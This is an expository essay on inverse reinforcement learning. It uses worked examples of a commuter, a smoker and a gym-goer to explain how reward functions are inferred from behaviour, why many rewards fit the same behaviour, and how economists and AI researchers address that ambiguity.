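# Inferring Human Preferences from Behaviour, and What Happens When a Machine Models People Better Than They Model Themselves

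## What it means to infer a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent can be a taxi driver, a shopper, an animal or a robot. The answer is a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Engineers have used IRL in robotics, self-driving cars and route recommendation, and biologists have used it to study animal behaviour. Some AI researchers hope it will let machines learn human preferences that nobody can write out in full. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put that hope into three principles in 2019, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) summarises: a beneficial machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and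 its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Wants are hard to infer from behaviour because quite different wants can lead to the same behaviour, and because people often fail to do what would get them what they want. Both problems are easier to understand if we first look at how wants lead to actions.

### From wants to actions

Nora is at a bus stop after work, and every ten minutes she can wait or walk home. There are two states (at the stop, at home) and two actions (wait, walk). The transition probabilities describe where each action leads. Walking is certain to get her home within ten minutes, while waiting gets her home with probability one half, because half the time no bus comes and she is still at the stop. Her reward function assigns −1 to ten minutes of waiting, −4 to the walk, and 10 to being home, which she collects once, at the next step. Each step of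 delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor, written $\gamma$, which for Nora is 0.8. Together with a starting state, these make up a Markov decision process.

A policy is a complete description of what an agent does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in every situation. Its value is the total discounted reward that it can expect to collect:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

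where $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the state it starts from and $R$ the reward function. Planning means finding the policy with the highest value. It is convenient to have a symbol for the worth of a single action, so $Q^*(s,a)$ stands for the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible from then on.

For Nora, walking is worth $-4 + 0.8 \times 10 = 4$. The value $V$ of waiting until a bus comes satisfies $V = -1 + 0.8\,(\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 V)$, which gives $V = 5$, so she should wait. If the immediate reward for walking were $-2$ instead of $-4$, walking would be worth 6. Waiting one more round, then walking if no bus had come, would be worth 5.4, so she should walk right away.

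### From actions back to wants

IRL runs this in reverse. The observer knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities, watches Nora at the stop on several evenings, and tries to recover the number she attaches to walking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem in much the same way. An observer sees the policy produced by someone's unknown reward function and tries to find a reward function as close as possible to the true one.

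The clearest way to write the inference down is Bayes' theorem. For a record $D$ of states and actions,

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

The first factor is the prior, which is how probable the observer considers each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour. The product multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, assuming that candidate is the true one. The chance that a bus arrives is left out because it doesn't depend on what Nora wants. As Bajgar and colleagues point out, these transition probabilities multiply every candidate by the same amount and so cancel.

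The observer chooses the prior. The second factor, $P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$, requires an assumption about people, because a reward function does not produce actions by itself. A person also has a planner, which is the process, with all its biases, that turns their reward function into a policy. The observer cannot see Nora's planner and has to assume one. This assumed planner is the behavioural model.

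The simplest behavioural model is perfect rationality, on which a person only ever takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. It is very brittle. Say the observer is considering two candidates, a walking cost of 4 and a walking cost of 2. One evening of waiting eliminates the second outright. If Nora then walks home the next evening, that eliminates the first as well, and the observer has no candidate left. (Only a walking cost of exactly 3, at which the two options tie, could account for both evenings.)

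Most work therefore assumes noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The person chooses better actions more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with their value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At zero she picks at random, and as it grows without limit she approaches perfect rationality. With $\beta = 1$, Nora waits 73% of the time if walking costs her 4 and 35% of the time if it costs her 2. An observer who starts at even odds and sees her wait three times ends up 90% confident in the higher cost. After two waits and one walk, the observer is 64% confident in it, whereas an observer who assumed perfect rationality would have had to rule out both costs.

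Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a language model to people's choices between pairs of its outputs, uses the same formula. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), RLHF usually uses one fixed $\beta$ to represent the overall noisiness of human judgement. A third standard model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Its formula has the same exponential form but a slightly different $Q$.

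There is no settled interpretation of the noise. The first Bayesian version of IRL, from 2007, treats it as error, so Nora meant to wait and slipped. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the two fields, that economists use nearly the same mathematics but assume Nora always does what is best for her. Her choices look random only because she can see things that the observer cannot. Perhaps she had a headache that evening and wanted some air. An observer who only counts walks and waits could fit either interpretation, and so couldn't tell whether her walk home was a mistake that a helpful machine should correct or exactly what she wanted.

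The inferred reward function also depends on the behavioural model. Suppose Nora is optimistic about buses and believes one comes nine times in ten. Waiting would then appeal to her even if she hardly minded walking, so her waiting is weaker evidence that she minds. If the model includes that belief, the same three evenings of waiting support a stronger dislike of walking with 73% confidence instead of 90%.

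A person may also still be finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering a taste for thrillers, while a recommendation system treats each choice as a sign of preference. The paper compares two assumptions an observer could make about such a learner. The first is only that her average regret shrinks to nothing over time. Regret here is the value she loses, by the true reward function, compared with the best possible policy. Under this assumption the observer can learn which action is best for her, but the paper proves that no method can guarantee to recover the sizes of her rewards. The second assumption is that she is noisily rational, acting on reward estimates that converge on the truth. A simple method based on how often she takes each action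 then recovers those sizes, once the observer has fixed their total. The stronger assumption helps because the frequency of her errors shows how close the options were in value, so an observer can learn more from someone who errs in a known way than from someone who never errs.

Skalse and Abate say bluntly that all of these models are far from how real people behave. They note that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. IRL mostly uses some form of noisy optimality instead.

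### Where the problem came from

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the mathematical problem back to control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the cost function it minimises. Paul Samuelson had proposed in 1938 that economists infer a consumer's preferences from her purchases, an idea that became known as revealed preference, and by the 1980s econometricians were estimating the rewards behind whole sequences of choices. The name "inverse reinforcement learning" and the machine-learning version of the problem date from Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and warned that the observed behaviour is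 optimal for a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

An observer who only wants a machine to act like Nora doesn't need to infer her reward function. Imitation learning fits a policy directly to the record of states and actions, without assuming the actions were good. Skalse and Abate remark that even when IRL is a step towards imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the real ones, as long as they help the machine imitate.

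One reason to want a person's real reward function is that a machine could use it to do better than the person. Suppose Nora is noisily rational and minds walking only a little, with a penalty of 2. She should always walk, but she waits 35% of the time. A perfect copy of her would also wait 35% of the time, and its policy is worth about 5.75 to her, compared with 6 for the best policy. A machine that had recovered her reward function could plan with it and walk every time. The gap is small in this example but could be larger in other settings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work from 2007 showing that a learner that infers the reward function can end up with a policy that outperforms the human it learned from.

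The second reason is that circumstances change. Suppose the bus company cuts the service so that a bus comes only one time in five. For the Nora with a walking cost of 4, waiting is now worth less than 2 and walking is still worth 4. A machine that copied her old behaviour would still wait most of the time, while one that planned with her reward function would walk. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that decision rules estimated under one government policy will shift when the policy does. For Cao and colleagues, this is why finding *some* reward that fits is not enough.

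Rawat and Rust describe a robotics experiment in which researchers trained two simulated four-legged "ants" from demonstrations, one by matching the demonstrator's behaviour and one by a method designed to extract a reward that would carry over to other settings. When the researchers disabled two of the legs, the first ant failed completely, and the second developed a new crawling gait. Using an inferred reward function in a new environment is called transfer. As evidence of transfer in people, Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model of preferences, estimated on the control group alone, accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. In the largest-scale example that they know of, Google Maps inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery,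 and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%.

All of this depends on having found the right reward function among the many that fit the old behaviour equally well.

### Bob, who smokes

Nora's errors are small and scattered. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe the harder case of a person who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. We will call him Bob and assume he tells anyone who asks that he wants to stop.

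Noisy rationality handles Bob badly. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on two candidate reward functions, one in which smoking is worth 1 more than not smoking and one in which it is worth 1 less, and $\beta = 1$. Each day that Bob smokes multiplies the odds in favour of the first by $e$, about 2.7. After ten days, the odds are about 22,000 to one that Bob prefers to smoke. Bob says he wants to stop, but this has no effect because the model doesn't include what he says. The observer still predicts his behaviour well, since it expects him to smoke the next day and he does. Evans and colleagues conclude that people depart from the optimum systematically, and that a model which treats these departures as random error can predict a person well while missing what he values.

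Bob also has a self-model, his own picture of what he will do, why he does it and what he values. A machine's model of Bob could be better than his own in any of these respects.

The machine might predict Bob's actions better than he can. If Bob says on Sunday that he won't smoke on Monday, and the machine predicts that he will smoke a dozen cigarettes, we can check both predictions by counting the cigarettes he smokes. If the machine's prediction is closer, then in the terms used above, it has the better estimate of Bob's policy.

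The machine might explain Bob's actions better than he does. Bob believes he smokes because his job is stressful. The machine's explanation is that he smokes whenever he has coffee, whether or not he is stressed. Counting his cigarettes won't show which explanation is right, but taking away his coffee for two weeks might. Here the machine has a better model than Bob does of his planner, the process that produces his smoking.

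Or the machine might model Bob's values more accurately than he does. Bob might say he wants to stop smoking when the machine infers that on balance he would rather smoke, or say he likes smoking when the machine infers that he doesn't. These inferences are claims about his reward function, and it is much less clear what anyone could count, or take away for a fortnight, to show who is right.

People who say that an algorithm "knows you better than you know yourself" usually have evidence of the first kind but often mean the third. The first does not imply the third, because the forecast "Bob will smoke tomorrow" is equally good whether he values smoking or is addicted and cannot stop.

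## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

An observer cannot work out a unique reward function from a person's behaviour, even with a correct behavioural model, which specifies exactly how the person's wants turn into actions, and knowledge of how likely each action is in every state. Cao and colleagues note that if the person keeps returning to every state, the observer can learn these probabilities by watching for long enough and counting how often each action follows.

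The simplest example is a reward function that gives every state and action the same reward. Every policy is then optimal, so the function fits any behaviour equally well.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Throwing out the constant reward function does not leave just one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They started with a perfectly rational person and rewards that depend only on the state. Let $a_1$ stand for whichever action the person takes in each state, $P_{a_1}$ for the table of transition probabilities under that action, $P_a$ for the same table under some alternative, and $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal exactly when

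$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every alternative } a$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the inequality holds in every state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this in a few lines. If the person always takes $a_1$, the values of the states satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. She collects the current state's reward whatever she does, so her actions differ only in where they lead. Action $a_1$ is best if the places it leads to are worth at least as much on average as the places any alternative leads to, or $P_{a_1} V \geq P_a V$. Substituting for $V$ gives the condition.

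Each of these inequalities is linear in the rewards, and many different reward functions usually satisfy all of them. If one reward function does, so does the same function multiplied by ten. Suppose Maya is either at home or at the gym and decides every hour whether to stay or switch. If she always goes to the gym and stays there, the inequalities reduce to one requirement, that the gym's reward is at least as high as home's. Rewards of 1 for the gym and 0 for home fit, and so do 1,000 and 0, or 5 and 4.99. The observer learns which place Maya prefers, if she has a preference, but not how strongly she prefers it.

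Even more reward functions fit the same behaviour if rewards can depend on the action. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer can then give a positive reward to whatever the person does and zero to everything else. This fits any policy that picks one action per state, but it amounts to assuming that Maya wants to do exactly what she does.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This gives an algorithm a definite answer to return, but the engineer chose the rule that produces it. Nothing in Maya's behaviour shows that she prefers what she does to the alternatives as strongly as the rule assumes.

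### What a noisy person reveals

Someone who errs in a known way reveals more, and Cao and colleagues work out how much more under the maximal causal entropy model, in which a person maximises her reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of her choices. Entropy measures how evenly she spreads her probabilities over the actions. A large $\lambda$ makes her nearly random, and as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero she becomes perfectly rational. Her policy is

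$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$, entropy bonus included.

If we divide the probabilities of two actions in the same state, $V(s)$ cancels, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their $Q$ values. If $\lambda = 1$ and Maya takes one action three times as often as another, the first is worth $\log 3$, or about 1.1, more to her. But that number only compares actions within one state, and $Q$ combines the reward she gets now with the reward she expects later.

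Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much this leaves open. Take any policy that gives every action some positive probability, and let $v$ be any function at all that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function produces that policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \;+\; v(s)$$

Only $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ comes from Maya's choices. It is never above zero, and it is lower for actions she takes less often. The term $v(s)$ is how good the observer supposes state $s$ is for her, and the sum is the discounted average of how good the observer supposes her next state will be. The total worth of an action is $v(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and subtracting the sum, which is the future part of that worth, leaves the immediate reward. So an observer who supposes that the gym is wonderful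 must also suppose that getting there is unpleasant, because otherwise Maya would go more often.

Half of the proof is just this algebra: any reward function that produces the policy must have this form, with its own value function in the place of $v$. It is less obvious that every $v$ works, however arbitrary. To see why, build $R$ from some $v$, let $V$ be the value function that $R$ really has, and write $g(s) = (V(s) - v(s))/\lambda$ for the gap between them. Under this model $V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, and putting $R$ into that formula gives

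$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s')\Big)$$

The right-hand side is an average of terms, each at most $e^{\gamma \max g}$. At the state where $g$ is largest, this gives $\max g \leq \gamma \max g$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, the largest gap cannot be positive. The same reasoning at the state where $g$ is smallest shows that the smallest gap cannot be negative. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, and $v$ is the true value function.

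Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free values, one per state. With 1,000 states and ten actions, the observer has to find 10,000 rewards and can choose 1,000 numbers freely. More data would not help, since the observer already knows the policy exactly. The problem also occurs outside finite tables. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

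The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so it depends only on how often the person takes each action in each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a standard form of IRL, when restricted to reward functions of this kind, is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the data. A system could therefore use IRL to find a reward function that reproduces the behaviour perfectly, yet learn nothing more than it would by copying the behaviour. Cao and colleagues add that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume the person doesn't look ahead, which amounts to assuming that $v$ is constant.

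### Potential shaping

Engineers had already encountered this ambiguity when designing rewards rather than inferring them. When they train an agent by reinforcement learning, they often want to add hints to its reward function without changing which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of hint, called potential shaping, never changes the best policy. The designer assigns any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$, and adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$.

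It works like a refundable deposit. The agent receives the potential of a state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves, so over a whole sequence of states nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The remainder depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best one is still the best. *Inverse RL*, a set of online notes, also gives the converse, that any addition other than potential shaping changes the optimal policies for some transition probabilities and some original reward function.

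The freedom to choose $v$ in Cao and colleagues' theorem is potential shaping again. Suppose two reward functions fit the same policy, one built from $v_1$ and the other from $v_2$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the logarithm terms and leaves potential shaping with $\Phi = v_1 - v_2$, averaged over the possible next states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that such a change does not affect a noisy person's behaviour. The change shifts $Q$ by the same amount for every action in a given state, and her choice probabilities depend only on the differences in $Q$ between actions.

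### Maya and the locked gym

Suppose Maya now stays half the time and switches half the time, wherever she is. Let $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, so that $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is $\log 0.5 = -0.693$ for every action. Here are the reward functions for two choices of $v$.

| State and action | $v = 0$ everywhere ("indifferent Maya") | $v(\text{Home}) = 0$, $v(\text{Gym}) = 2$ ("sporty Maya") |
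|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Home, switch | −0.693 | −1.693 |
| Gym, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Gym, switch | −0.693 | 1.307 |

Indifferent Maya doesn't care where she is or what she does. Sporty Maya dislikes the trip to the gym, likes being there, and likes the trip home most of all.

Both Mayas behave the same way. Indifferent Maya's options are always equal, so she stays half the time. For sporty Maya at home, staying is worth $-0.693 + 0.5 \times 0 = -0.693$ and switching is worth $-1.693 + 0.5 \times 2 = -0.693$, because the unpleasant trip exactly offsets the pleasure of arriving. At the gym, staying is worth $0.307 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.307$ and switching is worth $1.307 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.307$. Her options are tied in both places, so she too stays half the time.

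Now someone locks the gym. If Maya is at home and chooses to switch, she finds the gym shut and ends up back at home. Both actions now lead to the same place, so they differ only in their immediate rewards. An observer who thinks Maya is indifferent predicts that she will still stay half the time. For sporty Maya, staying is better by 1, so an observer who thinks she is sporty predicts that she will stay $e/(1+e)$, or about 73%, of the time.

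Other numbers would work as well as 2. If $v(\text{Home}) = 0$ and $v(\text{Gym}) = x$, the predicted chance that Maya stays at home once the gym is locked is $1/(1 + e^{-x/2})$. Setting $x = 20$ makes it 99.995%, and $x = -20$ makes it 0.005%, meaning she would almost certainly walk to the locked gym. Perfect knowledge of what she did while the gym was open is therefore compatible with any predicted chance strictly between 0 and 100%.

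This ambiguity did no harm while the gym was open. Suppose a machine makes Maya's choices to maximise her rewards, leaving out the entropy bonus. With the gym open, all policies from a given starting place are equally good for her, whether she is indifferent or sporty. Once the gym is locked, if the machine models her as indifferent, nothing in its objective stops it from sending her to the door every hour. If she is really sporty, each pointless trip reduces her reward by 1, and the discounted total loss is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$.

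Part of the ambiguity is harmless even then, because adding the same constant to $v$ in every state adds a constant to every reward, which doesn't change any choice in any environment. So only the difference between Maya's two free values, $v(\text{Gym})$ and $v(\text{Home})$, matters, and the prediction about the locked gym depends entirely on it.

A Bayesian observer can still consider one Maya more likely than the other, but only because of the prior. Each observed action is equally probable under both reward functions, so observing it doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. An observer who starts out thinking indifferent Maya is ten times as likely as sporty Maya will still think so after a million hours of watching.

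### How large the ambiguity is for each model of behaviour

Skalse and Abate work out which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart under each of the three standard behavioural models. They let the reward depend on where a step ends as well as where it begins, which adds another kind of ambiguity.

In the bus stop example, waiting ten minutes gave Nora a reward of −1, and a bus came half the time. Suppose instead that she enjoys the empty road and hates boarding, so that ten minutes of waiting gives her 9 if no bus comes and −11 if one does. The average is still −1, so she makes the same choices. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ is the state in which the step ends. It covers any change to the rewards that keeps the average the same for each state and action. It also allows any change to the reward for an outcome that never happens, so we can't learn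 from Nora's choices at the stop how much she would like to end up somewhere the bus doesn't go.

When the bus company cut its service to one bus in five, walking was the best choice for the original Nora. For the Nora who likes an empty road, the same cut raises the average reward for ten minutes of waiting from −1 to 5, so she should wait.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same policy for a noisily rational person exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for maximal causal entropy policies. Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the observer watched the person. So if the behavioural model is right and the environment stays the same, any reward function that fits the behaviour is good enough to plan with.

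For a perfectly rational person, the set of reward functions that fit is larger. The observer can choose any new value for every state, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly those values and all the others fall short by any amount. The same policies remain optimal, but the ranking of the rest usually changes. Suppose Nora can walk, take the bus or take a taxi, and she always takes the bus. A machine can safely choose the bus for her, but if the buses are full, it can't tell whether she would rather walk or pay for a taxi. Even identifying the optimal policies assumes that the person sometimes takes every action that ties for best. If she settles ties by habit, the observer may mistake an equally good option for a worse one.

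The two noisy models leave the same kind of ambiguity, but they make different assumptions about how people plan. A noisily rational person chooses according to the ordinary $Q^*$, so she makes errors now but plans as though she will make none later. Under maximal causal entropy, she chooses according to a "soft" $Q$, which accounts for her future randomness and includes the entropy bonus she will get from it, so she is drawn to situations with many options.

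A person chooses between two doors, neither of which gives an immediate reward. Behind the left door is a single option worth 1, and behind the right door are three options worth 0.5 each. With a discount factor of 0.8, and with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, a noisily rational person goes left about 60% of the time. For an entropy maximiser, the room on the right is worth $0.5 + \log 3$, or about 1.6, so she goes right about 62% of the time. She takes the inferior action more often than the superior one, which a noisily rational person never does. Skalse and Abate defend this as a description of people: someone who knows her own limits may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because a mistake on the direct train does less harm. The same behaviour will generally fit different sets of reward functions under the two models, so it matters which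 model is right.

Under all three models, this ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, no method can guarantee that a reward function inferred in the old environment has the right optimal policies in the new one. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, provided that the person's actions affect where she goes. They also measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1 that tracks the worst regret from using one in place of the other. The reward functions that fitted the old behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

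A tiny change in the world can matter so much because nothing limits the size of the hidden differences. Nora's rewards for waiting could just as well have been 999 without a bus and −1,001 with one. Then if the chance of a bus fell from 50% to 49%, her average reward for waiting would rise from −1 to 19.

These are worst cases, and few people have such strong preferences about a bus. The theorems rule out a guarantee that an inferred reward function will work in a new setting, but they do not show that a typical one will fail. Some have transferred successfully in robotics and in field experiments. The theorems do show that such successes depend on something besides the observed behaviour, such as a prior that favours modest rewards or a restriction on what the rewards can depend on.

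### The same problem in economics

According to Rawat and Rust, the field of economics called dynamic discrete choice arose independently of IRL but has the same difficulty telling reward functions apart. Kang proves that the standard versions of the two are the same model. In the economists' version, each option gets a random boost or penalty that Nora sees and the observer doesn't, drawn afresh at every choice from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. In the machine-learning version, she gets an entropy bonus instead. When the scales match, the two versions have identical policies, so nobody can tell them apart from a record of states and actions.

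The economists also reached the ambiguity result first. John Rust discussed the identification problem in 1994, and Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the proof in 2002. Cao and colleagues gave their proof, in reinforcement learning terms, in 2021.

Economists had to face this problem because they often want to predict what people will do under a policy that no one has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it much. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax, then used them to predict what would happen under other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could together leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. As in the locked gym example, such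 a forecast requires some assumption that picks one reward function out of the many that fit.

Economists usually assume that one action in each state, called the anchor action, has a known reward, often zero. For a shopper, the anchor might be buying nothing. One known reward per state is exactly enough to fix one free value per state. Kang shows how to recover the other rewards. The ratios of the choice probabilities give the differences in $Q$ between the anchor and every other action. The anchor's known reward and how often the person chooses the anchor then give an equation with a single solution for the value of every state. The remaining rewards follow by subtraction.

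Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, arguing that it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair as long as the environment stays the same, since every behaviour fits some reward function that respects the anchor, but it is less convincing for predictions about a changed environment. Suppose an economist sets the reward for staying to zero both at home and at the gym. The only reward function that then fits Maya's behaviour is zero for everything, so the economist predicts that she will stay at home half the time once the gym is locked. If she is really sporty, she will stay at home 73% of the time. Setting one reward to zero would have been harmless because it only removes the constant, but setting both to zero assumes that an hour at the gym is worth the same to her as an hour at home.

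Such an assumption is sometimes justified, as when a firm's accounts show what an action costs it. There is no similar record of what Maya enjoys, but an observer wouldn't need one if they could also watch her for a few weeks with the gym locked.

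## The view that more varied evidence can identify the reward

Some researchers think the ambiguity in IRL comes mostly from a lack of the right data. They propose watching people in more situations, such as Maya when the gym is locked, or asking them questions.

### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that doesn't

Amin and Singh (2016) made an early case for this view in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by separating two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises when different reward functions make the same policies optimal in every possible environment. Amin and Singh prove that, for a perfectly rational agent whose rewards depend only on the state, this amounts to adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which they compare to counting money in dollars or cents. Experimental ambiguity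 arises when different reward functions fit the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another, so observing the agent in a new environment can remove it.

Their example is an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen its path. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is eleven steps away and y only four, and the agent heads for y, then y must be worth something to it. The distances also indicate how much y is worth compared with x.

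An experimenter who could build any environment would need surprisingly few. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between staying in one state for ever and moving to another. An environment can hold many such pairs, so one environment is enough to halve the number of candidates. For every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for ever and a lottery that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the best. If it is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.4$, the state's reward lies 60% of the way from the worst to the best. The experimenter finds the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of possible $\alpha$, for all the states at once. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, this takes about 30 environments.

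Nobody can rebuild Maya's world 30 times, and Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic. They also consider an experimenter who has a limited list of environments and picks whichever one is guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidates. They prove that this rule is close to the best possible. They tested it on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the largest reward was 10. When they used only one maze, even the best combination of maze and settings gave an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square.

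Representational ambiguity is harmless as long as a machine serves one person, but the units of reward matter when it has to divide something between two people. Multiplying all of Nora's rewards by 100 would not change her behaviour, yet a machine that added her rewards to Maya's would then favour Nora in almost every dispute.

### Learning from surprises

A machine may not need to choose the environments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the machine acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Each task has a known goal, such as parking a car, and the person has unknown preferences that apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. If the machine's plan falls short by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$, the person is surprised and demonstrates what to do instead.

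The machine keeps a set of candidate reward functions and plans with the one at the centre. Each surprise rules out every candidate on one side of a hyperplane through that centre, and the remaining set is rounded out to an ellipsoid. With $d$ unknown rewards, each surprise shrinks the set's volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$, or about 4% when $d = 10$. The total number of surprises is therefore at most of order $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

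The machine might never identify the reward function this way. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough for it to copy the person from then on, so it has no need to learn more and doesn't. The approach is still an appealing answer to the locked gym because it limits how many times the machine can be wrong about Maya. But that limit can be very high, since $d^2$ alone is a million with 1,000 unknown rewards, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once.

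The person also has to notice the mistakes. Amin and colleagues suggest that a suboptimal plan shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it was suboptimal. That seems reasonable for parking, but less so for a pension, where someone might not notice a bad plan for 30 years.

### Maya in a second environment

The results so far assume perfect rationality. Cao and colleagues prove that if a person chooses noisily, as in the maximal causal entropy model, observing them in two environments is typically enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. Changing where actions lead, or how heavily the person discounts the future, changes how immediate reward and future value combine in $Q$, which lets the observer separate the two.

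The environments have to differ in the right way. Let $\gamma$ and $T$ be the discount factor and transition probabilities in the first, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde T$ those in the second. Suppose two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$, each assigning a number to every state, satisfy

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') \;=\; \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

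The condition is that the two sides can be equal only if at least one of the functions is constant. The left-hand side is a change to the rewards that would not affect behaviour in the first environment, and the right-hand side is one that would not affect it in the second. If the two sides could be equal in any other way, some real difference in rewards would not affect behaviour in either environment.

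Locking Maya's gym meets the condition. With the gym locked, staying and switching both leave her at home, so a change to her rewards at home is invisible only if it is the same for both actions. With the gym open, the invisible changes to those two rewards are $w(\text{Home}) - 0.5\,w(\text{Home})$ for staying and $w(\text{Home}) - 0.5\,w(\text{Gym})$ for switching, which are equal only if $w$ is the same at home and at the gym.

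The observer can now work backwards from her behaviour. If she stays at home 73% of the time, as sporty Maya would, staying must be better than a pointless trip by $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. The gym must then be worth 2 more than home.

A change in her discount factor would also work. Suppose the gym is open but Maya cares only about the current hour. If she is sporty, she now stays 73% of the time when she is at home and 27% of the time when she is at the gym, because she dislikes the trip there and likes the trip back. If she is indifferent, she still stays half the time wherever she is.

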